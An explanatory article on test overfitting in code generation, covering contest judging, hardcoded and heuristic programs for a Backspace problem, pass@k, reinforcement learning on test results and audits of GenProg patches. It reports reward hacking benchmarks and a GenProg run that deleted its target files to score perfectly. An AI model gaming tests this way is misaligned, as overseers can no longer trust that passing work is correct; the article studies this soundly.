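# Overfitting to sample tests in code generation, before and after test results became a training reward

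## Sample tests, hidden tests and the ways a wrong program can pass

Code generation is the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. The description may be English text, worked examples, or both. Most current work uses a large language model to write the program, though some systems use an evolutionary search. Proving that a program meets its description is rarely practical, so researchers run it on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Each pair of an input and its expected output is a test.

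*Test overfitting* means fitting a program to the available tests, by design or by accident, in a way that makes it fail on other valid inputs. The term comes from statistics, where a curve with enough free parameters can pass through every data point and still predict the next one badly. In the extreme case, a programmer can write a few lines of code that store the expected answers and print them. Programming contestants, automatic repair tools and language models have all done this. Overfitting matters more now that developers train models with test results as the reward, because a program that passes by overfitting earns the same reward as a correct one.

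### From submission to verdict

Much of the vocabulary, and many of the problems that researchers set for language models, come from programming contests. A contest problem statement usually tells a short story, then gives the task, the input and output formats, and limits on the input size. One or more worked examples follow, each pairing an input with its output. These are the *sample tests*, which research papers also call example, public or visible tests. The problem setters also write *hidden tests*, which the program's author does not see and which decide whether the judge accepts the program. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for exchanging contest problems, puts the two collections in separate directories named "sample" and "secret". It also bars test files from the directory in which a submission runs, so a program cannot open the file of hidden answers, and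 any answers stored in its code must be ones the author knew or guessed beforehand.

The contestant submits source code, and an automatic judge compiles it, runs it on the tests and checks the output. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, a program gets either "Accepted" or a verdict that names the failure: wrong answer, time limit exceeded, runtime error or compiler error. Blind guessing carries a modest penalty. Under ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), each rejected submission other than a compiler error adds 20 penalty minutes if the team later solves the problem.

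Codeforces, a website that holds contests nearly every week, judges programs in stages. Under the default rules that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted around 2012, the judge first runs a submission on a small number of "pretests". A contestant who has passed them may lock the problem, which prevents them from resubmitting, and then read the programs of others in the same group of about 40. Anyone who finds an input on which a rival's program fails scores 100 points for the "hack". The main set of tests runs only after the contest ends.

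ICPC tells contestants that "Accepted" means their submission was correct, but its advice to problem setters is more careful. In *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026) write that they want formally correct programs but judge them by testing. They suggest that judges ask themselves after the contest whether they accepted any program they should have rejected. A wrong program that passes every test the judges run on it is a *false positive*.

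### Four programs that pass one sample

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty called Backspace and part of one of its hidden tests. The input contains two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. A typist goes through s from left to right and either types each letter or presses Backspace instead. Backspace deletes the last letter on the line, or does nothing if the line is empty. The program must decide whether the typist can end up with exactly t. For example, if s is abcbd, the typist can produce bd by pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters, because the first press deletes nothing and the second deletes the c.

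The sample test is a single input with four cases, and a program must get all four right to pass. The last column below shows whether t is a suffix of s, meaning that s ends in t.

| s | t | Expected | Is t a suffix of s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | yes |
| ababa | bb | NO | no |
| aaa | aaaa | NO | no |
| aababa | ababa | YES | yes |

The shortest program that passes the sample tests ignores the input and always prints the expected sample answer. Submitting such a program is called *printing the sample output*.

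```python
print("YES\nNO\nNO\nYES")
```

A look-up program reads the input and returns a stored answer if the input matches a pair from the sample. For any other input, it returns NO.

```python
stored = {("ababa", "ba"): "YES", ("ababa", "bb"): "NO",
          ("aaa", "aaaa"): "NO", ("aababa", "ababa"): "YES"}
for _ in range(int(input())):
    s, t = input(), input()
    print(stored.get((s, t), "NO"))
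```

The suffix program applies a general rule and stores nothing. It prints YES exactly when s ends in t.

```python
for _ in range(int(input())):
    s, t = input(), input()
    print("YES" if s.endswith(t) else "NO")
```

The suffix column in the table matches the expected answer in every row, so this program passes too, but its rule is wrong. If s = abc and t = a, the typist can type a, type b, and press Backspace instead of c, which deletes the b and leaves a. The right answer is YES, but the program prints NO because abc does not end in a.

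The rule is tempting because it is half right. Whenever t is a suffix of s, the answer is YES, because the typist can press Backspace in place of every earlier letter, and Backspace does nothing on an empty line. The program is wrong only when the typist has to remove letters from the middle or end of s, and neither of the YES cases in the sample requires that.

A correct program compares the strings from the right. If the last letters match, it moves one step left in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also deletes an earlier letter, so the program skips two letters of s and compares again.

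```python
for _ in range(int(input())):
    s, t = input(), input()
    i, j = len(s) - 1, len(t) - 1
    while i >= 0 and j >= 0:
        if s[i] == t[j]:
            i, j = i - 1, j - 1
        else:
            i -= 2
    print("YES" if j < 0 else "NO")
```

Taking the first match found for each letter of t is safe, because any other match for that letter lies an even number of places further left. Any position reachable from that other match is also reachable from the first one found.

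The hidden test that Li and colleagues print begins with ten pairs. In the first four, t is again a suffix of s (eowhldode and dode, for instance). The fifth pair is wlclsnht and ct. Here ct is not a suffix, but the answer is still YES because the typist can keep the c and the last letter and erase the rest.

| Program | Sample test | s = abc, t = a | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the sample output | passes | wrong | fails: four answers where ten are due |
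| Look-up, otherwise NO | passes | wrong | fails on the first pair |
| Suffix rule | passes | wrong | fails on the fifth pair |
| Comparison from the right | passes | right | passes |

The suffix program would also have passed that test if the problem setters had stopped after four pairs, but more than a hundred further tests follow.

### Why examples cannot settle the matter

Many different programs can agree on a set of input and output examples and disagree on other inputs. Researchers met this problem long before language models, in programming by example, where the user supplies input and output pairs and a search looks for a program that reproduces them. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) gives the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, for which the user expects x times x. But x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) also fits all three, and for x = 5 it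 gives 31 instead of 25. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, explains that synthesis systems prefer simple programs or ask the user about a "distinguishing input", on which the candidates differ. The input abc with a distinguishes the suffix program from the correct one.

Choosing the simplest program doesn't help with Backspace, because the suffix program is shorter than the correct one. A contestant can tell that the suffix rule is wrong by reading the English text carefully, but a procedure that uses only sample results can't detect the error. One such procedure is *filtering*, which samples many programs from a fixed model and discards those that fail the sample tests, as AlphaCode did. All four programs above would pass this filter.

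Tests are even weaker for problems with few possible outputs. Verhoeff and colleagues warn that when the answer is only yes or no, the judge may accept a program that guesses. A program that flips a coin for each case has a 1 in 16 chance of passing the four sample cases of Backspace, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten cases.

### Special-casing and honest mistakes

*Special-casing*, which papers also call hardcoding, means recognising particular test inputs in the code and returning their stored answers. The look-up program is a pure case, and its author could hardly have believed that it solves the problem. A hurried contestant could submit the suffix program in good faith. It contains no string from the sample and gives right answers on many inputs that its author never saw. It still overfits, though as far as anyone can tell from the code, it does so by accident.

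An author who knows every test can extend the table to cover them, however many there are, and keeping the tests secret prevents this. Secrecy doesn't help against the suffix rule. Only a test whose input the rule gets wrong will expose it, so detection depends on which inputs are chosen.

The code often shows which kind of failure has occurred. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for constants in a program that also appear in the tests, and for chains of conditions that match exactly the test inputs. It then changes such an input slightly and runs the program again. If ababa in the first sample case is changed to cbaba, the correct answer is still YES, but the look-up program now prints NO. The suffix program passes this check and contains no suspicious constants. *TestJack* also examines the record of how a model arrived at its program, but treats signs of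 intent only as supporting evidence. That seems right to me, because anyone can check how the code behaves but not the motive behind it.

Test results alone are weak evidence of intent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (earning a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the task), sorts programs by whether they pass the visible tests and a held-out set. A cheating program would be expected to pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones, but the suffix program does the same without cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore does not treat this pattern alone as proof of hacking. A program can also pass both sets without solving the general problem. In three *EvilGenie* runs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did so with a heuristic, because the tests were poorly distributed.

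### The share of passing programs that are wrong

Suppose a model writes many programs for one problem. Let a be the probability that a sampled program is correct, and f the probability that it is wrong but passes the tests anyway. If correct programs always pass, a fraction a + f of all samples passes, and the wrong share among them is

**f / (a + f)**

With a = 1% and f = 0.5%, 10,000 samples contain on average 100 correct programs and 50 wrong ones that pass. The tests reject the other 9,850. This raises the share of correct programs from 1% to two thirds, but a user given one of the 150 remaining programs would still get a wrong one a third of the time.

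The share of passing programs that are wrong depends only on the ratio of f to a. On a harder problem, where f is still 0.5% but the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, that share rises to five sixths. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, every program that passes is wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't change the share, because the numbers of correct and wrong programs that pass grow in proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) compared ordinary unit tests with more thorough ones and found, as expected, that among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong.

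The formula is a simple form of Bayes' theorem. *CVeDRL* (2026) applies the theorem to tests written by a model. Because these tests may be faulty, the paper adds a probability p that correct code passes. The share of passing programs that are wrong then becomes f/(pa + f). With p = 80% and the figures above, that share rises from 33% to about 38%.

A "false positive rate" can be calculated with different denominators. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, checked 12 programs that had passed problems with only two tests each and found 8 of them, or two thirds, wrong. The paper reports a rate of less than 1% because it divides the 8 by 886, a count that includes all the problems the model failed.

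### Scores and rewards that rest on tests

The usual score for code-generating models, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the deciding tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n programs per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. For each problem they compute

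pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains no passing program. With n = 200 and c = 2, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 about 75%.

The count c includes every program that passes the tests, even if it is wrong, so a large k gives rare false positives as much credit as rare correct programs. If a model never solves a problem but one of its 200 programs is a false positive, the problem's pass@100 is still 50%.

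In *reinforcement learning on test results*, developers update a model to make programs that pass tests more probable. The tests that set the reward are the *reward tests*. Developers may show the model all, some or none of them, and this choice determines which wrong programs can receive the reward. If the Backspace sample were the whole set of reward tests, all four programs above would receive the full reward. If the reward tests were hidden, the look-up program would fail on the first YES case outside its table. The suffix program would keep passing until a test required removing a letter from the middle or the end.

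## Contestants who print the sample output

A contestant who runs out of time on a problem can still submit a program that prints the sample output. Whether this earns points depends on how the contest scores test results.

The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) holds contests for high school students in four divisions, from Bronze up to Platinum. Contestants usually get four hours for three problems worth 1,000 points in all, and move up a division if they reach a cutoff, typically around 750. In *Regarding Sample Input*, a thread on an unofficial USACO forum, a contestant asks whether a program may simply print the sample answer. One user replies that there is a "general consensus" that it may. The user adds that surprisingly many contestants would have won promotion if they had printed the sample output for the problems they didn't solve, but gives no figures.

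The claim can only be true if the sample test counts towards the score, and descriptions of the scoring differ on this. According to USACO Guide's *USACO FAQ*, an unofficial page by past finalists, each problem's 333 points are divided equally among its tests, and the page mentions no exception for the sample. With ten tests, each is worth 33 points. A contestant who had solved two problems would have 667 points, and passing one more test would be enough to reach a cutoff of 700.

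According to a later version of USACO Guide's FAQ, however, sample tests don't count toward the score. In the problem statement template in *Problemsetting for the USACO* (2022), a guide by one of the contest's problem setters, the list of scored inputs starts at number 3, which fits the later version. Printing the sample output may once have earned points at USACO, but it probably earns none now.

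According to contest information quoted on bboy_drain's Codeforces blog around 2014, a USACO contestant's program had to solve the sample before the contestant could see feedback on each of the judges' inputs. A contestant whose program failed the sample could therefore get this feedback by special-casing the sample, even if doing so earned no points.

In another reply in the forum thread, the writer recalls that many of the contestants promoted in one contest had just printed "yes" for a problem with a yes-or-no answer. The problem was Cow Evolution, from the Bronze division of the 2019 US Open, and *USACO Bronze 2019 Open*, by Choe, Chou and colleagues, provides a solution. On a problem like this, printing "yes" can also earn points on hidden tests, whether or not the sample counts toward the score.

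### One invented problem under different scoring rules

Suppose a problem called Route gives a map of one-way streets and asks whether a driver can get from the station to the harbour. The answer is YES for its one sample test and for eight of its twelve hidden tests, and NO for the other four. Printing the sample output therefore means always answering YES. A variant, Route Count, asks for the number of shortest routes, and none of its hidden tests has the same answer as its sample.

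| Scoring rule | Route: always YES | Route Count: print the sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Equal points per test, sample not scored | 222 of 333 points | 0 |
| Equal points per test, sample scored | 231 of 333 points | 26 of 333 points |
| All tests must pass (ICPC) | 0 | 0 |
| All tests in a group must pass, with a NO in each group (IOI) | 0 | 0 |
| Pretests, hacks and final tests (Codeforces) | 0 after the final tests | 0 |

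When each test carries its own points, a program that always answers YES earns two thirds of the score on Route. A USACO contestant who submitted it and solved the other two problems would reach 889 points, well above the typical cutoff. The organisers could add more NO tests, but then a program that always answers NO would earn more points. Using equal numbers of YES and NO tests is the best defence against both programs, but either one would still earn half the points.

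At ICPC, where a program must pass every test, the same program fails the first test whose answer is NO. It also can't print a memorised sequence of answers, because the ICPC judge restarts the program for each test. Rejected submissions add penalty time only on problems that a team later solves, so a team that has given up on Route can guess without penalty. But a program that picks YES or NO at random for each of the twelve hidden tests would pass them all only about once in 4,096 attempts.

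### Wrong programs that scored well at the IOI

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for high school students, traditionally divided the 100 points for each task among its test inputs. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) searched the tasks from 2003, 2004 and 2005 for wrong algorithms that were easy to find, easier to write than a correct one, and earned far too many points. He found four. In most cases he knew that contestants had submitted the same or similar programs.

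A 2004 task called Artemis asks for a rectangle containing exactly T of the given points. A few lines of code scored 80 points by trying rectangles until just before the time limit and printing the best one found. Several contestants wrote a correct algorithm that was somewhat slower than the official one, and they got about 40. The organisers had allowed larger inputs to defeat one brute-force program they knew of, and the correct but slower programs ran out of time on the larger inputs.

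Better tests would have helped with some tasks. In Rectangle, a 2005 task about a game with two heaps of tokens, a program that always tried to make the heaps equal scored 70 points. The strategy is wrong, but in almost all the tests the heaps started at similar sizes, and the program failed only on several small inputs that the organisers wrote by hand. For Hermes, a 2004 task, the organisers had promised that half the inputs would have up to 80 points to visit, but half had no more than 20. A simple program that made one choice against its usual rule scored 45 on them.

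No choice of tests could have prevented guessing from earning points on Farmer, another 2004 task. In the difficult cases the answer is either Q or Q − 1, and a program can pick one at random. Organisers can defeat a program that always makes the same choice by using tests with the other answer, but a random choice is right half the time on any test. Forišek calculated that random guessing would score at least 50 points on average whatever the tests, and about 90 on the tests used in the contest.

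He also describes a wrong program that would almost always get full marks. The task is to count how often a word occurs in a long text. A standard method computes a hash, a short number derived from the letters, for the word and for each stretch of text, and compares the letters only when the hashes match. The wrong program skips that comparison and counts every matching hash. Two different strings can share a hash, so it can count too many. But if it picks its hash function at random when it runs, the organisers can't prepare an input that reliably breaks it. Forišek objects to rewarding such programs because rare errors are the hardest to find before release and can do serious harm afterwards.

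### Why organisers grouped the tests

The Polish Olympiad in Informatics had a partial remedy, which the IOI used for several tasks when Poland hosted it in 2005. The organisers divided the tests into sets, and a program earned the points for a set only if it solved every input in it. They could then combine large random inputs with small, tricky ones that defeat most heuristics. If every set for Rectangle had included an input that the equal-heaps program failed, the program would have scored nothing.

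The drawback, as Forišek noted, is that contestants can lose even more points than before for a small mistake in a sound program. He similarly rejected ICPC's all-or-nothing rule for the IOI because many IOI contestants are beginners who often make minor mistakes. Burton and Hiron (2008), in *Creating Informatics Olympiad Tasks*, also wanted weaker students to earn partial marks with simple but inefficient solutions.

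Subtasks allow partial credit without awarding points for each test separately. A subtask is an easier version of the problem, with tighter limits on the input and its own points. According to TOKI, the IOI formally introduced subtasks in 2010. Under the IOI's 2026 rules, a program's score for a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in it. A slow program can therefore earn full marks for a subtask with small inputs, but only if it passes every test in that subtask.

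Suppose the organisers of Route form three groups of four tests, worth 20, 30 and 50 points. If each group contains a test whose answer is NO, a program that always answers YES earns nothing. If they put all four NO tests in the two harder groups, that program earns 20 points.

Test groups must be larger to stop programs that answer by coin flip, because the IOI keeps a contestant's best score for each subtask across up to 50 submissions. A coin-flipping program has a 1 in 16 chance of passing a group of four tests. If the contestant submits it 50 times with fresh random choices, the chance of passing at least once is 96%. With ten tests in the group, that chance falls to about 5%.

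Organisers can also change the question. Forišek suggested that Artemis could have asked for the exact number of minimal rectangles, so that finding one good rectangle would not be enough. Route Count fixes the same weakness in Route. He also proposed a separate "correctness set" of ten small inputs, and a program would have to solve all ten to score at all. Points would depend on a second set of larger inputs, on which a program would be allowed to crash or run out of time but not to give a wrong answer. *Problemsetting for the USACO* recommends a more modest measure, which is that people who propose a problem should preferably send in code for slow or wrong solutions, so that the organisers can check whether their tests reject it.

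### Paying rivals to find the error

Codeforces also rewards contestants for breaking each other's programs. Suppose Route starts at 500 points and loses 2 points each minute, and the pretests are the sample and three hidden tests with the answer YES. A contestant who submits the always-YES program after ten minutes sees "Pretests passed" and provisionally has 480 points.

A rival who has locked the problem can now open the program, see that it ignores its input and hack it with a map that has no route to the harbour. The rival earns the usual 100 points, and under MikeMirzayanov's rules the author's provisional score for the problem drops to zero. The rival loses 50 points for a failed hack, which discourages random attempts. If nobody reads the program, it still fails in the final tests.

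Printing the sample output can even lower a contestant's score. Each earlier attempt takes 50 points off a later correct solution, but a program that fails the first pretest doesn't count as an attempt. If the sample is the first pretest, a program that prints the sample output and fails the next test incurs the penalty, which it would have avoided by failing the sample.

Contestants disagree about how useful hacks are. In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, a Codeforces user who had set a round argues that organisers no longer leave pretests weak on purpose. The user says most hacks occur when the organisers have missed one popular wrong solution, and that whoever notices it first can hack about fifteen copies in the same room. The user complains that this earns some 1,500 points but has nothing to do with solving problems. The post is opinion, and the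 user admits to having done no research.

Hacks have also led people to write special cases that make a program fail. On demitronization's Codeforces blog, users discuss programs with a stored wrong answer for one particular input, apparently so that someone could hack them. One commenter thinks that people were practising. In *The one who did this is a genius*, shevlopmes (2024) reported that many programs from another round would have been correct without two needless conditions. shevlopmes guessed, without offering proof, that a problem setter had planted the code among cheaters and removed from the pretests the inputs that would expose it.

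### Which shortcuts count as fair

The IOI has a written rule about exploiting the tests. Contestants can learn about the hidden inputs from the feedback on their submissions. For example, a contestant can submit a program that runs forever if the input has more than 500 items and otherwise prints a wrong answer. The verdict for the first test in a subtask, "timed out" or "not correct", then shows whether that input has more than 500 items. With 50 submissions, a contestant can learn enough to recognise some tests and store their answers in the program.

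The IOI treats this as cheating only if the program would solve significantly fewer tests after the organisers replaced them with an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed. A program that always answers YES on Route is legal because it would do about as well on the new tests, while a table of answers worked out from the feedback would fail on them.

Under *ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022), which the IOI's scientific committee approved, code is highly suspicious if it singles out one test, for example by checking whether an array has exactly 31,337 elements and the number 42 in third place. But contestants may knowingly submit a program that fails on many valid inputs and hope that the tests contain none of them, as long as they didn't get the idea from the test data. The suffix program for Backspace would be legal even if its author knew it was wrong.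 If such a program scores because the tests are weak or its random choices were lucky, the committee doesn't regard that alone as a reason to change the tests.

The USACO forum reply takes a different position. It accepts printing the sample output, heuristics and partly correct programs, but not lookup tables for other inputs. It objects to contestants who compute the answers beforehand with a program that would exceed the time limit and then submit only the table. Another contestant asks about a solution to the problem MooBuzz that stores eight numbers and combines them with a formula. Two replies allow it because the program still computes the answer.

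A complete table of precomputed answers doesn't overfit, since it is right for every valid input. It would still pass after the IOI replaced the tests, although the IOI's 50 KiB source code limit leaves little room for large tables. According to the forum reply, contestants may also print the sample output, which is right for only one input.

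## GenProg: evolving program repairs against a test suite

Like contestants who print the sample output, automatic program repair tools can produce wrong programs that pass the tests, but these programs have no author who could know they are wrong. A repair tool takes a buggy program and its test suite and searches for a *patch*, a change to the code that makes every test pass. GenProg, the best-known early tool, grew out of *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009). Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, changes them at random and breeds from those with the highest scores. GenProg scored each program by a weighted count of the tests it passed, more than a decade before researchers used test results to train language models by gradient descent.

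### How the search works

The user supplies two kinds of tests. The buggy program already passes the positive tests, which describe behaviour the patch must preserve, and fails the negative test, which triggers the bug. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) explains the method with a flaw in a small web server called nullhttpd. A client sending data in a POST request first states the data's length, and the server uses that number without checking it. If an attacker states a negative length, the data overruns the memory reserved for it, which can crash the server or give the attacker control of it.

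GenProg then proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that only the negative test reaches are the most likely to be edited. Those that a positive test also reaches are edited rarely or never, and statements that the negative test doesn't reach stay as they are.
2. It creates 40 variants of the program by random edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two. GenProg takes the other statement from the same program and never writes new code.
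3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score, called the fitness.
4. It discards variants that don't compile or pass no test, and picks 20 parents from the rest, with a preference for high fitness.
5. It pairs the parents and exchanges their code beyond a random cut-off point, then makes further random edits. The results form the next generation.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until a variant passes every test or ten generations have gone by.
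7. If a variant has passed, GenProg removes every change that it doesn't need in order to pass.

The fitness formula in these experiments was

**fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)**

Suppose nullhttpd has only two tests. The positive test requests an ordinary page. The negative test sends the attack and checks that the server is still running.

| Variant | Ordinary page | Attack | Fitness |
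|---|---|---|---|
| Original server | passes | fails | 1 |
| Ignores every request | fails | passes | 10 |
| Ignores every POST request | passes | passes | 11 |
| Checks the stated length | passes | passes | 11 |

Le Goues and colleagues use the server that ignores every request to show why GenProg needs positive tests. One positive test is not enough, because a server that can no longer handle POST requests would score as well as a properly repaired one. Their experiment used six positive tests, some of them POST requests, and GenProg found a five-line patch that sends the data through another part of the server, which checks its length.

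GenProg found a passing patch for each of 16 C programs in at least one of 100 trials, and in 77% of trials on average. The paper defines a repair as a patch that makes the program pass its tests, but the authors also read the patches and ran the repaired programs on other inputs. They concluded that the patches were not "fragile memorizations". Some patches removed features, though. The one for PHP, a programming language, disabled single-character replacement and returned the text unchanged. The authors defend this as a legitimate response to a security hole, but concede that disabling a feature could do harm elsewhere.

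GenProg's search receives only a score for each variant, not the contents of the tests, and it can only rearrange or delete existing code. It could therefore hardly build a look-up table of expected answers like the one for Backspace. It can much more easily delete code that the tests don't check.

### The empty list and the missing files

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that had surprised the people running them. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. In Python, such a check could look like this:

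```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))
```

GenProg changed a sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so this program passed, as would one that always returned the single number 7. They didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. People who write tests for a colleague can leave this check out, because no colleague would try to fix a sorting program by discarding the data.

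In another set of experiments, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and because of how the test function was written, every program in the population then received a perfect score.

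Only the program that output an empty list overfit the tests in the strict sense, since it earned its score through its output. The file-deleting program changed the scoring itself, which it could do because it ran with access to the answers. Kattis guards against this by keeping test files out of the directory where a submission runs. In a third project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

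Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. They also report that the researchers in all three projects eventually got properly improved programs after changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### From 55 repaired bugs to 2

A larger experiment made GenProg famous. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). All 105 runs cost $403 in rented computing time.

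Three years later, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches from GenProg and two related tools, AE and RSRepair, which replaces the evolutionary search with a random one. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave correct outputs for all the inputs in the test suite, and checked separately whether it removed the bug.

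| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg patched, none of the patches produced the right outputs even on the inputs GenProg had used. Some of the tests didn't check the output at all, only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means it finished without an error. A program can return that code without doing anything useful.

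The 18 remaining bugs had plausible patches, but for 16 of them every such patch was wrong. Repair researchers now call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and *overfitting* if it passes them but is incorrect.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some introduced new security holes. To see how much GenProg's evolutionary search added, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

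They then added tests that exposed the faults in the wrong patches, corrected the scripts that had checked only the exit code, and ran GenProg again on those bugs. It found no patches. Better tests only help reject wrong patches, and the edits GenProg could make seldom included a correct one. A later system could express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those.

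Reviews often quote this audit as a percentage. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives the three tools overfitting rates of 92% to 98%. Those figures match the share of attempted bugs that got no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg), including bugs for which the tool found no plausible patch. Among bugs with a plausible patch, the share without a correct one is 80% for RSRepair and 89% for GenProg and AE. The paper also cites a 2018 study by Le and colleagues, which found that 73% to 81% of machine-made patches overfitted on two collections of small programs, IntroClass and Codeflaws.

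### Repairing with one test suite and checking with another

In the same year as Qi's audit, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting without relying on people to judge patches by reading them. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six short programs that students had submitted as homework in a first programming course. One assignment, for example, asked for the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites of six to ten tests each. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers generated most of the other with a tool that looks for inputs covering every branch of a model solution.

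They gave one suite to GenProg or to TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) and used the other to check the resulting patch. A patch that passed the first suite but failed some tests in the second had overfitted. The two suites could also swap roles.

The patches often broke behaviour that the repair suite didn't cover. Overall, neither tool was likely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one, and TrpAutoRepair often made such programs worse. Patches overfitted more when the repair suite covered less of the code. The instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests. GenProg's last step, removing unnecessary edits, didn't reduce overfitting, despite earlier claims that it would.

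Students overfitted as well. The automatic grader told them how many tests their latest submission had passed but not what the tests were, and their grade was proportional to that number. When Smith and colleagues checked the students' bug fixes against the other suite, the tools did no worse than the students. The students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the tools would fare against professional developers, and the researchers note that such small programs limit how far their results generalise.

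### Objections to the audits

The gap between 55 and 2 comes partly from different definitions. Le Goues and colleagues counted patches that passed the tests, as they said they would. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) also say in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* that judging correctness may be partly subjective. For example, the PHP patch switches off a feature, which may be acceptable to someone under attack but useless to someone who needs that feature.

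Judges sometimes disagree about whether a patch is correct. Ye and colleagues describe a bug for which three tools produced the same patch. One team had called it correct, another had called it overfitting, and a third had marked it unknown. Outside experts hired for another study judged it to be overfitting. After an exchange of emails, the teams that had marked it overfitting and unknown agreed that it was correct. Ye and colleagues also found ten incorrect patches that their authors had published as correct. Subjectivity is a weaker objection to the 2015 audit, however, because for every patch they called incorrect, Qi and colleagues produced a test on which the patched program visibly goes wrong.

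A second objection is that the tests are at fault. Yuan and Banzhaf (2017), in *ARJA*, attribute incorrect patches mainly to weak test suites rather than to the repair tools. Martinez and colleagues call a bug *under-specified* if its tests check so little of the expected behaviour that a trivial deletion passes. Qi and colleagues themselves found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of functionality, so there was nothing to repair in those cases. These points partly excuse the tools, but they don't make the patches any more correct, and users of such tools will usually have weak tests.

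The third concerns the choice of bugs. Martinez and colleagues doubt that any benchmark so far reflects the real mix of bugs, and they ran a new experiment on Defects4J, a different benchmark of real bugs from Java projects with extensive modern test suites. They tried 224 of its bugs with jGenProg, their own version of GenProg for Java. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 5, or 2.2% of the 224. Of the other 22 patches, they judged 18 incorrect and couldn't decide on 4. The teams later agreed that one of those 4 was correct, which would raise the count to 6.

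For one bug, jGenProg produced the same fix as the developers, restoring a missing argument in a function call. In another, a function was supposed to return an array of random samples but crashed while filling it. jGenProg's patch deleted the line that filled the array, so the function returned an unfilled array of the right length. The test passed because it checked only the length.

The study also covered Nopol, which uses a constraint solver instead of evolution. It records the values of variables while the tests run, then builds a new condition that makes all the tests pass. Nopol patched 35 bugs, 5 of them correctly. Martinez and colleagues observe that when the tests describe the expected behaviour well, incorrect patches tend to fit the test data instead. For instance, if the failing test uses a 2 × 2 matrix, a patch may work only for matrices of that size. This is close to special-casing,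 and a tool that can write new conditions has more scope for it than one that can only move existing statements around.

Better search does help find correct patches. Yuan and Banzhaf's tool, ARJA, separates the choice of where to edit from the choice of what to insert, so that good parts of different patches combine more easily. On the same 224 bugs, it found passing patches for 59 and correct ones for at least 18. The share of patched bugs with a correct patch rose from 19% to about 31%, but the number without a confirmed correct patch also rose, from 22 to as many as 41.

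Generating extra tests has helped less. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), which also used these 224 bugs, reports that additional tests often changed which patch a tool produced but rarely turned an incorrect patch into a correct one. New inputs are easy to generate, but each one needs an expected output. If the generator takes that output from the buggy program, a correct patch may fail the new test.

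### How much of this was evolution?

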